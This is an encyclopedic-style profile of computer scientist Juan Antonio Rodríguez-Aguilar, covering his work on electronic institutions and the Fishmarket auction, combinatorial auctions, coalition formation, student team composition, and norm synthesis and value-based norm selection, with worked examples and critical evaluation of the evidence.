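# Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar: from electronic institutions to value-aligned AI

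## Career and doctoral work on electronic institutions

Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar is a computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), in Bellaterra near Barcelona. He works on multi-agent systems and, more recently, on AI that acts in line with human values. Most of his research is joint work.

In this field, an agent is a program that decides for itself how to act in pursuit of a goal, such as software that bids at auction for its owner. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment and affect one another. A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action in given circumstances, such as requiring a buyer to pay for a box of fish once the auctioneer has declared it sold. Value alignment is the problem of ensuring that an agent's behaviour agrees with human values. Rodríguez-Aguilar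 wrote his doctoral thesis on electronic institutions, software that fixes and enforces the rules by which agents from different owners interact. He turned to values much later, and the earliest thesis on ethics he has supervised dates from 2018.

### Career

Rodríguez-Aguilar earned his first degree in computing at the Autonomous University of Barcelona in 1993 and a master's in computer vision there in 1998. He had begun his doctoral research two years earlier, on a grant from the Catalan government. From October 1999 to November 2000 he studied electronic markets at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to his speaker biography in Western Sydney University's *Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar*. The Autonomous University awarded him the doctorate on 25 July 2001 for *On the design and construction of agent-mediated institutions* (2001). Pere Garcia and Carles Sierra, both of IIIA,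 supervised the thesis.

In 1999, while still a doctoral student, he founded iSOCO (Intelligent Software Components) with fellow PhD students. It became CSIC's first spin-off. According to his official curriculum vitae (Rodriguez Aguilar, 2024), Banco Santander invested 12 million euros in 2000, and the firm Clever Global later bought the company. He led the development of software for "strategic sourcing", which helps companies negotiate purchases with suppliers.

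He returned to IIIA in March 2003 on a Ramón y Cajal contract, a competitive Spanish research fellowship. CSIC gave him a permanent post as a scientist in June 2005, promoted him in August 2018 and made him a research professor, its highest scientific grade, on 18 February 2021. Rodríguez-Aguilar lists twelve former doctoral students on his website. He supervised eight of them with Jesús Cerquides, his collaborator on auctions, or Maite López-Sánchez, his collaborator on norms and values.

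The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) elected him a fellow in 2013, and in 2024 he joined the board of the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS). Since 2024 he has represented Spain's Ministry of Digital Transformation in an OECD expert group on AI in the labour market, and since 2025 he has represented CSIC as an AI expert in Science Europe, an association of research organisations. He says he became a member of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, in 2024, but the Barcelona School of Economics gives the year as 2025 in its profile, *Juan Antonio Rodríguez Aguilar*.

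### From the Blanes fish market to FM96.5

Rodríguez-Aguilar's doctoral work grew out of a fish auction. Pablo Noriega had studied the market hall at Blanes, a fishing port on the Catalan coast, where an auctioneer sells the catch by calling out descending prices. In his own doctoral thesis at IIIA, *Agent Mediated Auctions* (Noriega, 1997), he observed that the market, besides bringing buyers and sellers together, sets and enforces conditions on how fishermen present and deliver their goods, who may take part, how people behave at the site and whether they honour their commitments.

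Noriega proposed building institutions for software agents. He treated the agents as parties to a dialogue with shared conventions, so that rules of conduct became rules about who may say what, to whom and when. He called these environments agent-mediated institutions, and he added the idea of a "governor" that would make each agent follow the rules. Treating interaction as dialogue is practical because software can check whether a message is allowed at a given moment without access to the reasoning behind it.

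Rodríguez-Aguilar was already working on the implementation. Noriega credits him, Julian Padget and Sierra with material for the chapter on FM96.5, an auction house written in Java. The four described the system in *FM96.5 A Java-based electronic auction house* (1997).

Rodríguez-Aguilar's own thesis, which IIIA published as the book *On the Design and Construction of Agent-mediated Electronic Institutions* (2002), carried this further. In the foreword, Garcia and Sierra credit Noriega with the basic concepts and Rodríguez-Aguilar with giving them a clear operational semantics, meaning an exact step-by-step account of what happens when a computer runs them. They also single out the infrastructure and the many technical decisions that made an institution run. Garcia and Sierra supervised the thesis, so they are not neutral judges of it, but the division of labour they describe fits Noriega's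 acknowledgements.

The central piece of that infrastructure is the interagent, which Rodríguez-Aguilar developed with Francisco Martín and Enric Plaza. An interagent is a program through which a trading agent and the market exchange all their messages. The market owns the interagent and loads it with a conversation protocol, which specifies which messages are allowed at each point. Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2000), in *Trading Agents in Auction-based Tournaments*, describe interagents as the computational counterpart of the mediator that Noriega had left as an abstract role.

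They used pushdown automata for the protocols. Like a finite-state machine, a pushdown automaton changes state as messages arrive, but it also has a stack of memory, so it can set aside the context of a conversation and return to it later. A buyer agent can only ask for admission, bid or leave, and it receives the market's announcements of prices, sales, fines, collisions and expulsions. The protocol allows a bid only after the auctioneer has called a price.

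The connection was deliberately crude. The trading agent started the interagent as a child process on its own machine, and the two exchanged lines of text. A designer could therefore write the trading agent in any language that could start another program, and no one at the market needed to know its internal workings.

### One round in the Fishmarket

FM96.5 copies the layout of the real market. Business takes place in separate "scenes", each run by a program that acts as a member of the market's staff. Sellers register their goods with a seller admitter, which sets a starting price, and sellers set a reserve price, the lowest they will accept. Buyers register with a buyer admitter and pay through a line of credit that a buyer manager opens and updates, as IIIA-CSIC explains in *The Virtual FM*, a page of the software's 1998 users' guide.

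In the auction room, the auctioneer offers the goods in the order they were delivered. He calls a starting price for each one, waits, and calls a lower price if nobody answers. Each call has four possible outcomes.

- Nobody bids. The auctioneer lowers the price by one step. If it has reached the reserve price, he withdraws the good.
- One buyer bids and has enough credit. The good is sold, and the buyer manager deducts the price.
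- One buyer bids without enough credit. The buyer manager fines him a set fraction of the price, and the auctioneer restarts the round at a higher price. A buyer who cannot cover even the fine has to leave the room.
- Two or more buyers bid at the same price. This is a collision: nobody gets the good, and the auctioneer restarts at a higher price. After a set number of collisions in a row he picks one of the bidders at random.

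*To Bid or not To Bid* (Béjar and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2001) reports the full settings of a tournament held in 2000 at the Technical University of Catalonia (UPC). The price fell by 50 euros every half second. The fine was 25% of the price, and a restart raised the price by 25%. As an example under these settings, suppose that a box of prawns opens at 4,000 euros, with a reserve price of 1,600, and that its buyer can expect to resell it for 6,000.

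The auctioneer opens the bidding for the box at 4,000 and lowers the price in steps of 50. Buyers A and B both bid at 3,800, so the auctioneer declares a collision and restarts at 3,800 × 1.25 = 4,750. The price falls until buyer C bids at 4,000. C has only 1,500 in credit, so the sale fails, and the fine of 4,000 × 0.25 = 1,000 leaves C with 500. (With only 900 in credit, C could not have paid the fine and would have had to leave.) The round restarts at 4,000 × 1.25 = 5,000. This time A doesn't wait for 3,800 and bids alone at 3,900. A's credit drops from 9,000 to 5,100, and A gets a box that should bring a profit of 2,100. The auctioneer has called 44 prices in about 22 seconds.

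A then collects the box in the buyers' settlement scene, and the seller goes to the seller manager for the money.

The rule against endless collisions can fail because the published algorithm resets the collision count to zero whenever a price passes without a bid. The random draw therefore settles only ties that recur immediately, at the restarted price. If A and B had both kept waiting for a price of 3,800 or less, they could have collided at 3,800 repeatedly without triggering the draw.

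### Tournaments between trading agents

Writing a trading agent for such a market is hard because prices, goods and rivals keep changing and the agent must make each decision within a fraction of a second. In the *Introduction* to the same users' guide, IIIA-CSIC explained that developers needed somewhere to build and tune their agents before entering them in competitive markets. Rodríguez-Aguilar, Martín and colleagues (1998), including Noriega, Garcia and Sierra, therefore extended the auction house into a test-bed.

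Experimenters could now set everything the worked example took as given: the price step, the delays, the fine, the credit, the supply of goods, and how much buyers knew about one another. They could run the same market repeatedly, and the software recorded every event so they could go through an auction step by step afterwards. Ready-made opponents and code templates in three languages made it easier to get started. Students built some of the parts. The projects Rodríguez-Aguilar supervised between 1997 and 1999 include two on monitoring auctions and one on new bidding protocols.

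The tournaments scored agents on trading profit and favoured improvement. An agent's score was the sum, over all auctions, of its profit in auction *k* multiplied by ln(*k* + 1). With ten auctions, a euro earned in the last counts about three and a half times as much as one earned in the first. A fine for breaking the rules left an agent with less to spend, but the score included no separate penalty.

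Sixteen agents, each built by three undergraduates, competed in the 2000 tournament at UPC, in groups of four over three elimination rounds. Every buyer began each auction with 17,500 euros, but the number of boxes of fish varied at random. Most teams saw that the best strategy depended on the ratio of money to fish. In a short auction of about 20 boxes, money was plentiful, so it made sense to buy close to the starting price. In a long one of up to 75 boxes, the money ran out first, so an agent could wait until its rivals had spent theirs and then pay little more than the reserve price. That price was secret, and agents that kept revising their estimate of it during play did better than those that assumed a fixed percentage.

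The winner, HumbleJES, had the simplest strategy of the four finalists. It compared the resale value of the remaining goods with the buyers' total remaining credit and applied a fixed profit target. If its rivals could not afford the resulting bid, it offered just over what they could pay. The Pretender, which used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to maximize reward), came third. Béjar and Rodríguez-Aguilar conclude that sophisticated strategies had no evident advantage over simple ones, but add that learning might help in a more changeable market.

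The result is weak evidence against learning. It rests on one final between four agents, and The Pretender discarded what it had learned after every auction, so it could hardly benefit from a score that favoured late improvement. The results were also different in an earlier tournament at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), where Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar found that the winner and the weakest of the few agents they examined both used elaborate strategies. The winner used rules that its designers had tuned by training beforehand. The weakest looked for similar situations in past auctions, but a tournament of at most twenty auctions provided too few of them.

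Practice seems to have mattered more than technique, since most of the agents eliminated in the first round at UPC came from teams that had not taken part in the private warm-up tournaments.

### From an auction house to electronic institutions

Very little of this machinery is specific to trading fish. Rodríguez-Aguilar and his colleagues separated the parts that any rule-governed meeting of agents would need. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, by Arcos, Esteva, Noriega, Sierra and Rodríguez-Aguilar, sets out the general model. Its running example is a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices.

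The model starts with a shared vocabulary and a set of roles. Only the institution's own staff may play internal roles, such as the manager who runs the double auction. Outsiders enter as traders and then act as buyers or sellers. All interaction takes place in scenes, which are conversations with a fixed protocol. The designer draws each protocol as a graph. The nodes are the states of the conversation, and each arrow is labelled with the message or lapse of time that moves the conversation from one state to the next. An arrow can also carry a condition, for example that a bid in an English auction must exceed the one before it.

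Scenes form a network, the "performative structure", which determines where an agent in a given role can go next and whether it may open a new scene or only join one in progress. In the double auction, traders first meet in a room where the manager matches them by the goods they are interested in, then move to a trading room as buyers or sellers.

Norms connect what happens in one scene to what must happen in another. In simplified form, a norm reads

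uttered(*s*, *w*, *i*) ∧ *e* → uttered(*s′*, *w′*, *i′*) ∧ *e′*

If an agent has uttered message *i* in state *w* of scene *s*, and condition *e* holds, then message *i′* must follow in state *w′* of scene *s′* and satisfy condition *e′*. For example, a fish market might have the norm that a buyer who wins a box at price *p* in the auction room must pay *p* in the settlement scene.

The team built tools for each stage of the work. A designer draws up the institution in ISLANDER, which checks that agents cannot get stuck between scenes, can always reach the exit, and can get to the scenes where a norm requires them to act. SIMDEI simulates the institution with different populations of agents. aBUILDER generates skeleton code for the agents, and AMELI runs the finished institution and enforces its rules.

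### What enforcement from outside can and cannot do

These institutions are for open systems, where nobody knows the participants in advance. Different people write the agents, in different languages, and each agent pursues its owner's advantage. Arcos and colleagues conclude that one cannot expect such agents to follow the rules, so the platform has to enforce them. In the tournaments, this enforcement let a learning agent, a rule-based agent and an agent that searched old cases trade under the same protocol, without the organisers having to trust or even read their code.

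The Fishmarket enforces its rules in two ways. It blocks messages that the protocol does not allow, and it lets bids without credit through but fines the bidder afterwards. Blocking works on any agent, whereas an agent that cares little about money, or stands to gain more than the fine, may break the rule anyway. Duties are harder still to enforce, because a mediator can stop a message but cannot make a debtor send one. The auction house avoids this difficulty by holding the buyers' credit itself and taking payment at the moment of sale.

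All of this applies only to messages inside the institution, which are the only actions in the model. Arcos and colleagues state that they formalise the society, not the inner workings of its members. An institution therefore constrains what agents do but not what they want. Suppose two buyers agree outside the market never to bid for the same kind of fish. Prices fall and the sellers lose money, even though every message the two buyers send is correct. A designer who foresaw the scheme could try to write a norm against it, but the interagents could check only the pattern of bids, and an honest buyer who doesn't want a certain kind of fish would produce the same pattern.

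The designer sets the rules. ISLANDER can verify that agents are able to obey a norm, but it cannot test whether the norm is fair or worth having.

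## Auctions and coalition formation

The Fishmarket sold one box of fish at a time, but a manufacturer that needs an engine has to compare combinations of purchases. It can buy the engine finished, or buy the parts and pay someone to assemble them, and the right price for the parts depends on what assembly costs. After his return to IIIA, Rodríguez-Aguilar worked with Cerquides and others on auctions that settle such choices automatically. They also worked on coalition formation, which divides agents into groups so that the groups' total worth is as high as possible. Both problems are difficult because they require picking the best of a huge number of combinations.

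### Bidding for production steps

A combinatorial auction lets people bid for a bundle of goods, so someone who wants a pair of shoes need not win the left shoe first and then hope to win the right one. *Bidding Languages and Winner Determination for Mixed Multi-unit Combinatorial Auctions* (2007), by Cerquides, Endriss, Rodríguez-Aguilar and his doctoral student Andrea Giovannucci, extended the idea to production by letting bidders offer to turn some goods into others. Giovannucci, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Cerquides had already described auctions in which the buyer could do this.

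Such an offer is a transformation, written as a pair (*I*, *O*), in which the bidder will deliver the goods *O* after receiving the goods *I*. If *I* is empty, the bidder is selling, and if *O* is empty, it is buying. A bid consists of one or more transformations and a single price, which is positive if the bidder pays and negative if it wants to be paid. A baker who needs dough and the loan of an oven, and charges 20 rupees for a cake, would bid ({oven, dough}, {oven, cake}) at −20.

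Bidders can also link bids, for example by offering either of two deals but not both. The team proved that a list of mutually exclusive bids can express any preferences over a finite number of finite bundles.

Winner determination is the problem of choosing which bids to accept so that the result is best for the auctioneer. Suppose a buyer owns nothing, needs one engine and receives three bids:

- Firm A sells a finished engine for 100: ({ }, {engine}), −100.
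- Firm B sells a kit of parts for 40: ({ }, {kit}), −40.
- Firm C assembles a kit for 45: ({kit}, {engine}), −45.

Accepting B and C costs 85 and saves 15, but only if the kit arrives first. The solution is therefore a sequence of transformations rather than a set of bids. If *M*ₘ(*g*) is the number of units of good *g* that the buyer holds after step *m*, then

*M*ₘ(*g*) = *M*ₘ₋₁(*g*) + *O*ₘ(*g*) − *I*ₘ(*g*)

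and step *m* is allowed only if *M*ₘ₋₁(*g*) ≥ *I*ₘ(*g*) for every good. With B first, the buyer holds one kit when C needs it. With C first, the buyer holds none and the sequence fails. A valid sequence must also take a bundled bid whole or not at all, respect the bidders' either-or conditions and leave the buyer with the goods it wanted. The best one has the highest sum of prices, here −85.

In this example the buyer could accept B and C and sort out the timing afterwards. This doesn't work when bids depend on each other in a circle. Suppose firm D will supply a kit once it has a mould, and firm E will supply an engine and a mould once it has a kit. The totals balance, with an engine left over, but neither firm can start unless the buyer already owns a mould or a kit. Cerquides and colleagues point out that earlier models of combinatorial exchange would have accepted such a deal.

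Cerquides and colleagues also note that truthful bidding remains each bidder's best strategy in their auctions under a standard payment rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which gives each winner a bonus equal to the value it adds. The rule can be expensive for the buyer. Without B, the buyer would have to spend 100 instead of 85, so B receives its bid of 40 plus a bonus of 15, or 55. The same reasoning gives C 60, so the buyer pays 115 for an engine that firm A offered at 100. Later that year, Giovannucci, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues summarized the project in *Mixed Multi-unit Combinatorial Auctions for Supply Chain Management* (2007). They still listed the design of payment rules as an open problem, and noted that bids could express order but not explicit time constraints such as deadlines.

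### How large an auction a computer can solve

Deciding whether any solution brings in more than a given amount is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary combinatorial auctions. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The 2007 paper expressed the problem as an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities over whole-number variables that commercial software can solve. The program has a yes-or-no variable for every transformation at every possible position in the sequence, so 100 transformations need about 10,000 variables.

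To test this, the team needed realistic bids, because purely random ones would have involved senseless conversions at absurd prices. Meritxell Vinyals, another of Rodríguez-Aguilar's doctoral students, led the work on a generator that priced each transformation by the difference in value between its inputs and its outputs. If the parts of an engine cost $850 and the engine sells for $1,000, a car maker should pay less than $150 for assembly. In *Towards a Realistic Bid Generator for Mixed Multi-Unit Combinatorial Auctions* (2007), Vinyals, Giovannucci and colleagues then ran the integer program on auctions with 40 to 200 transformations. Solving time grew exponentially in all four types of auction they tried.

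Giovannucci reduced the number of variables by working out in advance which transformations could depend on which others. The program draws an arrow from one transformation to another whenever the first produces something the second uses. It groups transformations that form a circle, because any of them might have to come first. It then fixes the order of the groups and restricts each transformation to its own group's positions. This cuts the variables from nine to three in the engine example, and from 121 to 19 in an example with eleven transformations and two circles. The team proved that the only solutions lost are reorderings of ones that are kept.

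In *Computationally-efficient Winner Determination for Mixed Multi-Unit Combinatorial Auctions* (2008), Giovannucci, Vinyals and colleagues compared the two programs on generated auctions with 20 goods and up to 300 transformations, allowing 80 minutes for each. The old program reached its limit at about 120 transformations, while the new one began to run out of time above 250. Near 100 transformations, the old program typically took about 70 times as long. Even with the new program, the time still grows exponentially, and a supply chain for a real car engine could easily involve more than 250 offers.

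Giovannucci completed his thesis on these auctions in 2008. *Solving Sequential Mixed Auctions with Integer Programming*, by Mikhaylov, Cerquides and Rodriguez-Aguilar, describes a later design that lets bidders build the supply chain step by step. This is meant to reduce computation and spare bidders from guessing which goods will matter.

All of this assumes one auctioneer who sees every bid. Three of the theses listed on Rodríguez-Aguilar's website look at ways to spread the work. Toni Penya-Alba (2014) studied approximate algorithms for forming supply chains without central control. Vinyals (2011) and Marc Pujol-González (2014) worked on distributed constraint optimisation, in which each agent sets its own variables and exchanges messages with the others to find the best joint result.

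Rodríguez-Aguilar's software for company purchasing at iSOCO came before mixed auctions, so its commercial use isn't evidence of how mixed auctions perform in actual procurement. The tests in Vinyals's and Giovannucci's papers measure computing time on artificial bids, and neither paper reports a purchase made through a mixed auction.

### Why grouping agents is hard

Coalition formation starts from a function *v* that gives the worth of every possible group. The task is to divide the agents into groups *C* so that the sum of *v*(*C*) is as high as possible. Trying every division quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Three agents can be divided into groups in 5 ways, ten in 115,975, and twenty in about 52 trillion. A computer checking a million divisions a second would need more than a year and a half to get through those for twenty agents.

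Often most of these divisions are impossible because people will share a car or an energy contract only with someone they know. A network can represent this constraint, with each link joining two agents who are willing to work together. A group is allowed only if all its members are linked, directly or through other members. If ten agents stand in a line, each linked only to its neighbours, dividing them means choosing which of the nine links to cut, so 2⁹ = 512 divisions remain. Denser networks rule out fewer divisions, and the general problem is still NP-complete.

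*Algorithms for Graph-Constrained Coalition Formation in the Real World* (2016) presents CFSS, an algorithm built around such networks. Filippo Bistaffa and Alessandro Farinelli, then at the University of Verona, wrote the paper with Cerquides, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Sarvapali Ramchurn. CFSS starts with every agent alone and merges two linked groups at a time. Once it has explored everything that follows from a merger, it forbids that link and tries the next, so it never reaches the same division twice. The restriction carries over to later mergers, so if A and D must stay apart and A joins C, then C and D must stay apart too.

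CFSS saves work by abandoning branches early. This works only if the value is the sum of a part that merging never lowers (such as bulk discounts) and a part that merging never raises (such as the cost of running a group, counted as a negative number). At any point, CFSS takes the discounts the agents would get if every merger still permitted took place, and adds the negative running costs of the groups formed so far. No division further down the branch can be worth more than this total.

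For example, four households, A, B, C and D, might be linked in a row. Buying energy together saves 6 euros across the link A–B and 2 euros across each of B–C and C–D. Running a group costs 1 euro for two members, 3 for three and 6 for four.

1. All four households start alone, with a worth of 0.
2. CFSS merges A and B. The worth is 6 − 1 = 5, the best so far.
3. It adds C, for 8 − 3 = 5, which is no better. Adding D as well could give at most 10 − 6 = 4, so it stops there.
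4. It goes back, forbids B–C and merges C with D. The two pairs are worth 8 − 2 = 6, a new best.
5. It returns to the start, forbids A–B and merges B with C. The links still allowed can save 4 euros at most, and this group already costs 1, so nothing on the branch can exceed 3. CFSS drops it without examining the group of B, C and D.
6. With B–C forbidden too, only C and D can merge, for at most 2 − 1 = 1. The search ends with two pairs.

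In tests with 30 agents on moderately sparse networks, CFSS found the best division after examining at most 0.32% of the possibilities. Trying first the links that split the network into two roughly equal halves made CFSS about three times as fast on average.

### Test results, and shared rides

The main alternative to CFSS was DyCE, which stores a value for every group and runs out of memory at around 30 agents. On networks taken from Twitter's social graph, CFSS was at least 10,000 times faster with 30 agents and could handle up to 45. DyCE was faster on denser networks. When each new agent joined with three links instead of one or two, it solved the energy-buying problem 44 times faster than CFSS.

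That problem, which Vinyals, Bistaffa, Farinelli and Alex Rogers had introduced in 2012, also provided the largest realistic test. Households that buy together have steadier total demand, so they can meet more of it from the cheaper long-term market. The researchers used consumption records from 2,732 British households, though the links between the households were artificial or taken from Twitter. Finding the best division was infeasible at this size, but CFSS can stop at any time and bound how far its solution is from the best. After 100 seconds, its solution cost at most about 12% more than the optimum.

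This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the two energy prices in the test were close, at 80 on the short-term market and 70 on the long-term one. Even households that bought everything alone at the higher price would pay only about 14% more for energy than if they had bought it all at the lower price. C-Link, a quicker method that follows a single promising path, also found solutions up to 9% better in the same time, but it does not show how close they are to the optimum.

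Ridesharing fits the same scheme. A group is a carload of people connected through a social network, and its value depends on the cost of driving to all their pick-up points and destinations. Bistaffa and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Sharing Rides with Friends* (2015), in which Bistaffa, Farinelli and Ramchurn reduced travel costs by up to 36.22% on realistic map and social data. Rodríguez-Aguilar was not an author of that study. The Barcelona School of Economics (BSE) credits his work with leading to a ridesharing simulator that helps policymakers assess the benefits of shared mobility. These calculations can show how much driving a good grouping would save if people accepted it, but not how many people would accept it, which is probably the harder question for a city.

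### Composing student teams

Dividing a class into teams of a fixed size is a form of coalition formation. Ewa Andrejczuk, who completed her thesis under Rodríguez-Aguilar in 2018, worked on it with him, Carles Sierra and others. Their model scores each team on proficiency and congeniality. Proficiency measures how closely the members' abilities match what the task requires, with penalties for too little ability and for too much. Congeniality rewards a balance of men and women and a mix of personalities, including at least one introvert and one outgoing, decisive member. Students' answers to 20 questions place them on four scales derived from Carl Jung's theory of personality.

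The value of a class is the product of its teams' scores. Two teams that score 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.27, while two that each score 0.6 give 0.36, so the method favours even teams over one strong team and one weak one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the usual form of a coalition problem.

Andrejczuk, Bistaffa and colleagues (2019), in *Synergistic Team Composition*, compared two ways of finding the best teams, using data from 210 students. The exact method lists every possible team, of which there are 12,271,512 for 48 students in teams of six. SynTeam starts with random teams, then repeatedly picks two and redivides their members in the best way until it stops finding improvements. It was at least 100 times faster than the exact method for 42 students in teams of six. Its results reached more than 95% of the best possible value when proficiency counted most and more than 75%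 when congeniality did, and were weakest for pairs. The researchers recommend the exact method for teams of up to three. The web application Eduteams uses SynTeam to propose teams after a teacher describes the task and the students take the two tests.

A good score on this scale helps students only if the scale measures something that matters, and the evidence on personality is mixed. The same paper cites studies that link average personality traits to team performance, but also a study of student teams that found no meaningful connection. It supports the questionnaire partly by citing the method's inventor, Douglass Wilde, who reported that the number of prize-winning teams at Stanford tripled within a decade. There was no comparison group, so the increase could have had many causes.

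Andrejczuk, Roig and colleagues (2017), in an earlier paper also called *Synergistic Team Composition*, tried the method on two classes of 24 at the Institut Torras i Bages, a state school near Barcelona. SynTeam divided each class into teams of three based on congeniality alone. Tutors predicted how well each team would do, and the students then spent a week on a project that a panel of teachers marked. The researchers ranked the teams by their marks and compared this ranking with the tutors' predictions and the model's scores, using a distance that is 0 when two rankings agree completely.

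| Ranking of the teams | Distance from the actual ranking |
|---|---|
| Model, 80% proficiency and 20% congeniality | 0.15 |
| Tutors' predictions | 0.28 |
| Random order | 0.42 |

The model came closer than the tutors, but there were only 16 teams, and the 80:20 weighting was the one that turned out to fit best. The researchers also calculated proficiency from the students' marks in their school subjects, so much of the result may mean only that students with good marks elsewhere got good marks on the project. The model beat the tutors only when proficiency had a weight above 20%. Congeniality alone, which was SynTeam's only basis for forming the teams, did not beat them.

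More importantly, the study tested only prediction. SynTeam composed every team, so there was no comparison group to show whether its teams learned more or worked better than teams chosen by a teacher or at random.

According to BSE, Eduteams has more than 50,000 users, including over 2,000 educators and 40,000 students. Teachers seem to find it a convenient way to divide a class into teams. To find out whether it improves learning, someone would have to assign classes at random to Eduteams or to the teacher's usual method and compare the results.

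Athina Georgara extended the work on human teams in her thesis, *Trustworthy task allocation for human teams* (2023).

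## Norms, and choosing them by the values they serve

An electronic institution enforces norms that a designer has written. Rodríguez-Aguilar went on to work with Maite López-Sánchez of the University of Barcelona on whether software could find the norms itself, and then on how to choose between norms that serve different moral values. A moral value is a principle, such as safety or civility, by which people judge actions good or bad. They supervised doctoral theses on both questions and later turned norms into rewards for learning agents.

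### Finding norms by watching for conflicts

Andrés García-Camino, an earlier doctoral student of Rodríguez-Aguilar's, wrote his thesis on regulating open systems. In 2009 he and Rodríguez-Aguilar, with Carles Sierra and Wamberto Vasconcelos, published a rule-based way of programming norms for electronic institutions. A person still had to think of the norms, and Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues note in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems* that this takes time. Computing norms in advance is no easier, because it requires a description of every state the system can reach, and an open system changes as agents come and go.

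IRON, a program that writes norms while the agents are running, does not need such a description. Javier Morales, López-Sánchez, Vasconcelos, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford and others presented it in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2013). They adapted its grammar for norms from García-Camino's work. In 2015 Morales completed a doctoral thesis on the automated synthesis of norms under López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar.

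Each norm in IRON pairs an action with a condition, which describes only what an agent can perceive. For example, ⟨left(>), obl(stop)⟩ obliges a car to stop if it sees a car on its left heading across its path. IRON starts with no norms and repeats four steps at every tick of the clock:

1. It compares successive snapshots of each part of the system and looks for conflicts, such as collisions.
2. For each conflict, it writes a norm that might have prevented it, drawing on similar situations in the past.
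3. It checks what happened when agents obeyed or broke each norm, and updates the norm's scores.
4. It merges norms that work well into more general ones, and splits or drops norms that work badly. The agents then receive the revised set.

Each norm has two scores. Effectiveness depends on what happens when agents obey the norm, and necessity on what happens when they break it. With the weights that Morales and his co-authors used, the latest evidence counts as

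effectiveness: *s* / (*s* + 5*c*)

necessity: 2*h* / (2*h* + *u*)

where *s* and *c* are the numbers of times that agents obeyed the norm without and with a collision, and *h* and *u* are the numbers of times that they broke it with and without one. If cars obey a norm ten times and crash once, its effectiveness is 9/(9 + 5) = 0.64. If they break it ten times and crash five times, its necessity is 10/(10 + 5) = 0.67. IRON blends each new result with the norm's previous score, so one unlucky crash does not decide its fate.

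A norm that stays below 0.2 on either score is a candidate for removal, and norms that stay above 0.6 on both are candidates for merging. IRON adopts a general norm that cars must stop for traffic from the left, regardless of what is on the right, only after the separate norm for each possible situation on the right has met the threshold for merging.

IRON can measure whether a norm is necessary only when an agent breaks it. If every agent always obeyed, IRON would have no evidence about which norms were unnecessary.

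### A junction without traffic lights

The researchers tested IRON on a simulated crossing of two roads on a 19 by 19 grid. Three cars entered at every tick, which kept the roads crowded. Each car could see three cells (left, front and right), and a norm could describe each cell in six ways. This allowed 6³ = 216 norms and 2²¹⁶ possible sets of norms, too many to try one by one.

Although cars ignored the norms 30% of the time, IRON settled on a stable set in all 100 simulations, and each set prevented collisions as long as cars complied with it. In a typical run, the first collision came at tick 13 and IRON made its last change at tick 3,349. By then it had tried 16 norms and 20 sets of norms, and its final set contained four norms.

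One of the four was the familiar rule of giving way to traffic from the left. Its necessity was 0.90, because breaking it usually led to a crash. Another required a car to stop when the car in front was heading the same way. Its necessity was only 0.33, because breaking it seldom did any harm, though some collisions would have happened without it.

Cars that followed the four norms took 27.1 ticks on average for a journey that would take 19 without stops. Cars controlled by traffic lights took 46.1. Both systems prevented every collision, so IRON's norms were clearly better here. But the lights let in traffic from only one of the four directions at a time. Many real junctions let opposite directions go together, which would probably narrow the gap.

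Morales and colleagues also varied how often cars disobeyed the norms. IRON always found a stable set of norms when the violation rate was 50% or lower. It succeeded less often at higher rates, and never above 80%.

IRON needs someone to define what counts as a conflict. This is easy for collisions, but a set of norms could prevent every crash and still make pedestrians wait far longer than drivers, and neither score would reflect that difference.

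### Choosing norms by the values they promote

Wooldridge first had the idea of selecting norms by the moral values they serve, according to the acknowledgements in Marc Serramia Amoros's doctoral thesis, *Value-aligned norm selection* (2021), which López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar supervised. Serramia, Wooldridge, López-Sánchez, Rodríguez-Aguilar and others had set out the problem in 2018 in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*.

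The decision-maker supplies a list of candidate norms, the conflicts between them, and a value system, which is a set of moral values with an order or weights saying which matter more. The decision-maker also states how far each norm promotes or demotes each value, from −1 to 1. The program then looks for the set of norms *N* with the highest value alignment, which in simplified form is

Σ *r*(*v*) × *prom*(*n*, *v*), summed over every norm *n* in *N* and every value *v*

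where *r*(*v*) is the weight of value *v* and *N* may not contain two norms that conflict. One way to get weights from a ranking is to give the lowest value a weight of 1, and every other value 1 plus the weights of all the values below it. Two values then get 1 and 2, and three get 1, 2 and 4.

Suppose a town has to choose among three norms for a street, and cares about safety and mobility.

| Norm | Safety | Mobility | Score if safety ranks first | Score if mobility ranks first |
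|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cars must stop for waiting pedestrians | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B. Pedestrians must wait until no car is coming | −0.5 | +1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C. Cars must not park in the bus lane | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A and B conflict, because drivers and pedestrians would wait for each other. If safety ranks first, the best set is A and C, with a score of 2. If mobility ranks first, it is B and C, with a score of 2.5.

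Anyone can do this by hand with three norms, but with hundreds of norms and many conflicts the number of sets becomes enormous. Serramia Amoros therefore expressed the task as an integer program for standard optimisation software, as Rodríguez-Aguilar had done for auctions.

The obvious objection is that someone had to supply the ranking of the two values, which decided the result. Someone also had to decide that norm A promotes safety by exactly 1 and demotes mobility by half as much. Serramia Amoros accepts that such numbers may be hard to give, and offers two methods that don't need them. Both turn the ranking of values into a ranking of norms, and then into a ranking of sets of norms. The simpler method uses only whether a norm promotes a value, while the other allows labels for different degrees of promotion and demotion.

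Working with rankings can also prevent several norms that promote a minor value from outweighing one that promotes the most important value. This can happen when scores are added. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, five norms that fully promote the least important value score 5 in total, while one that fully promotes the most important value scores 4. However, these methods still start from a ranking that somebody has chosen.

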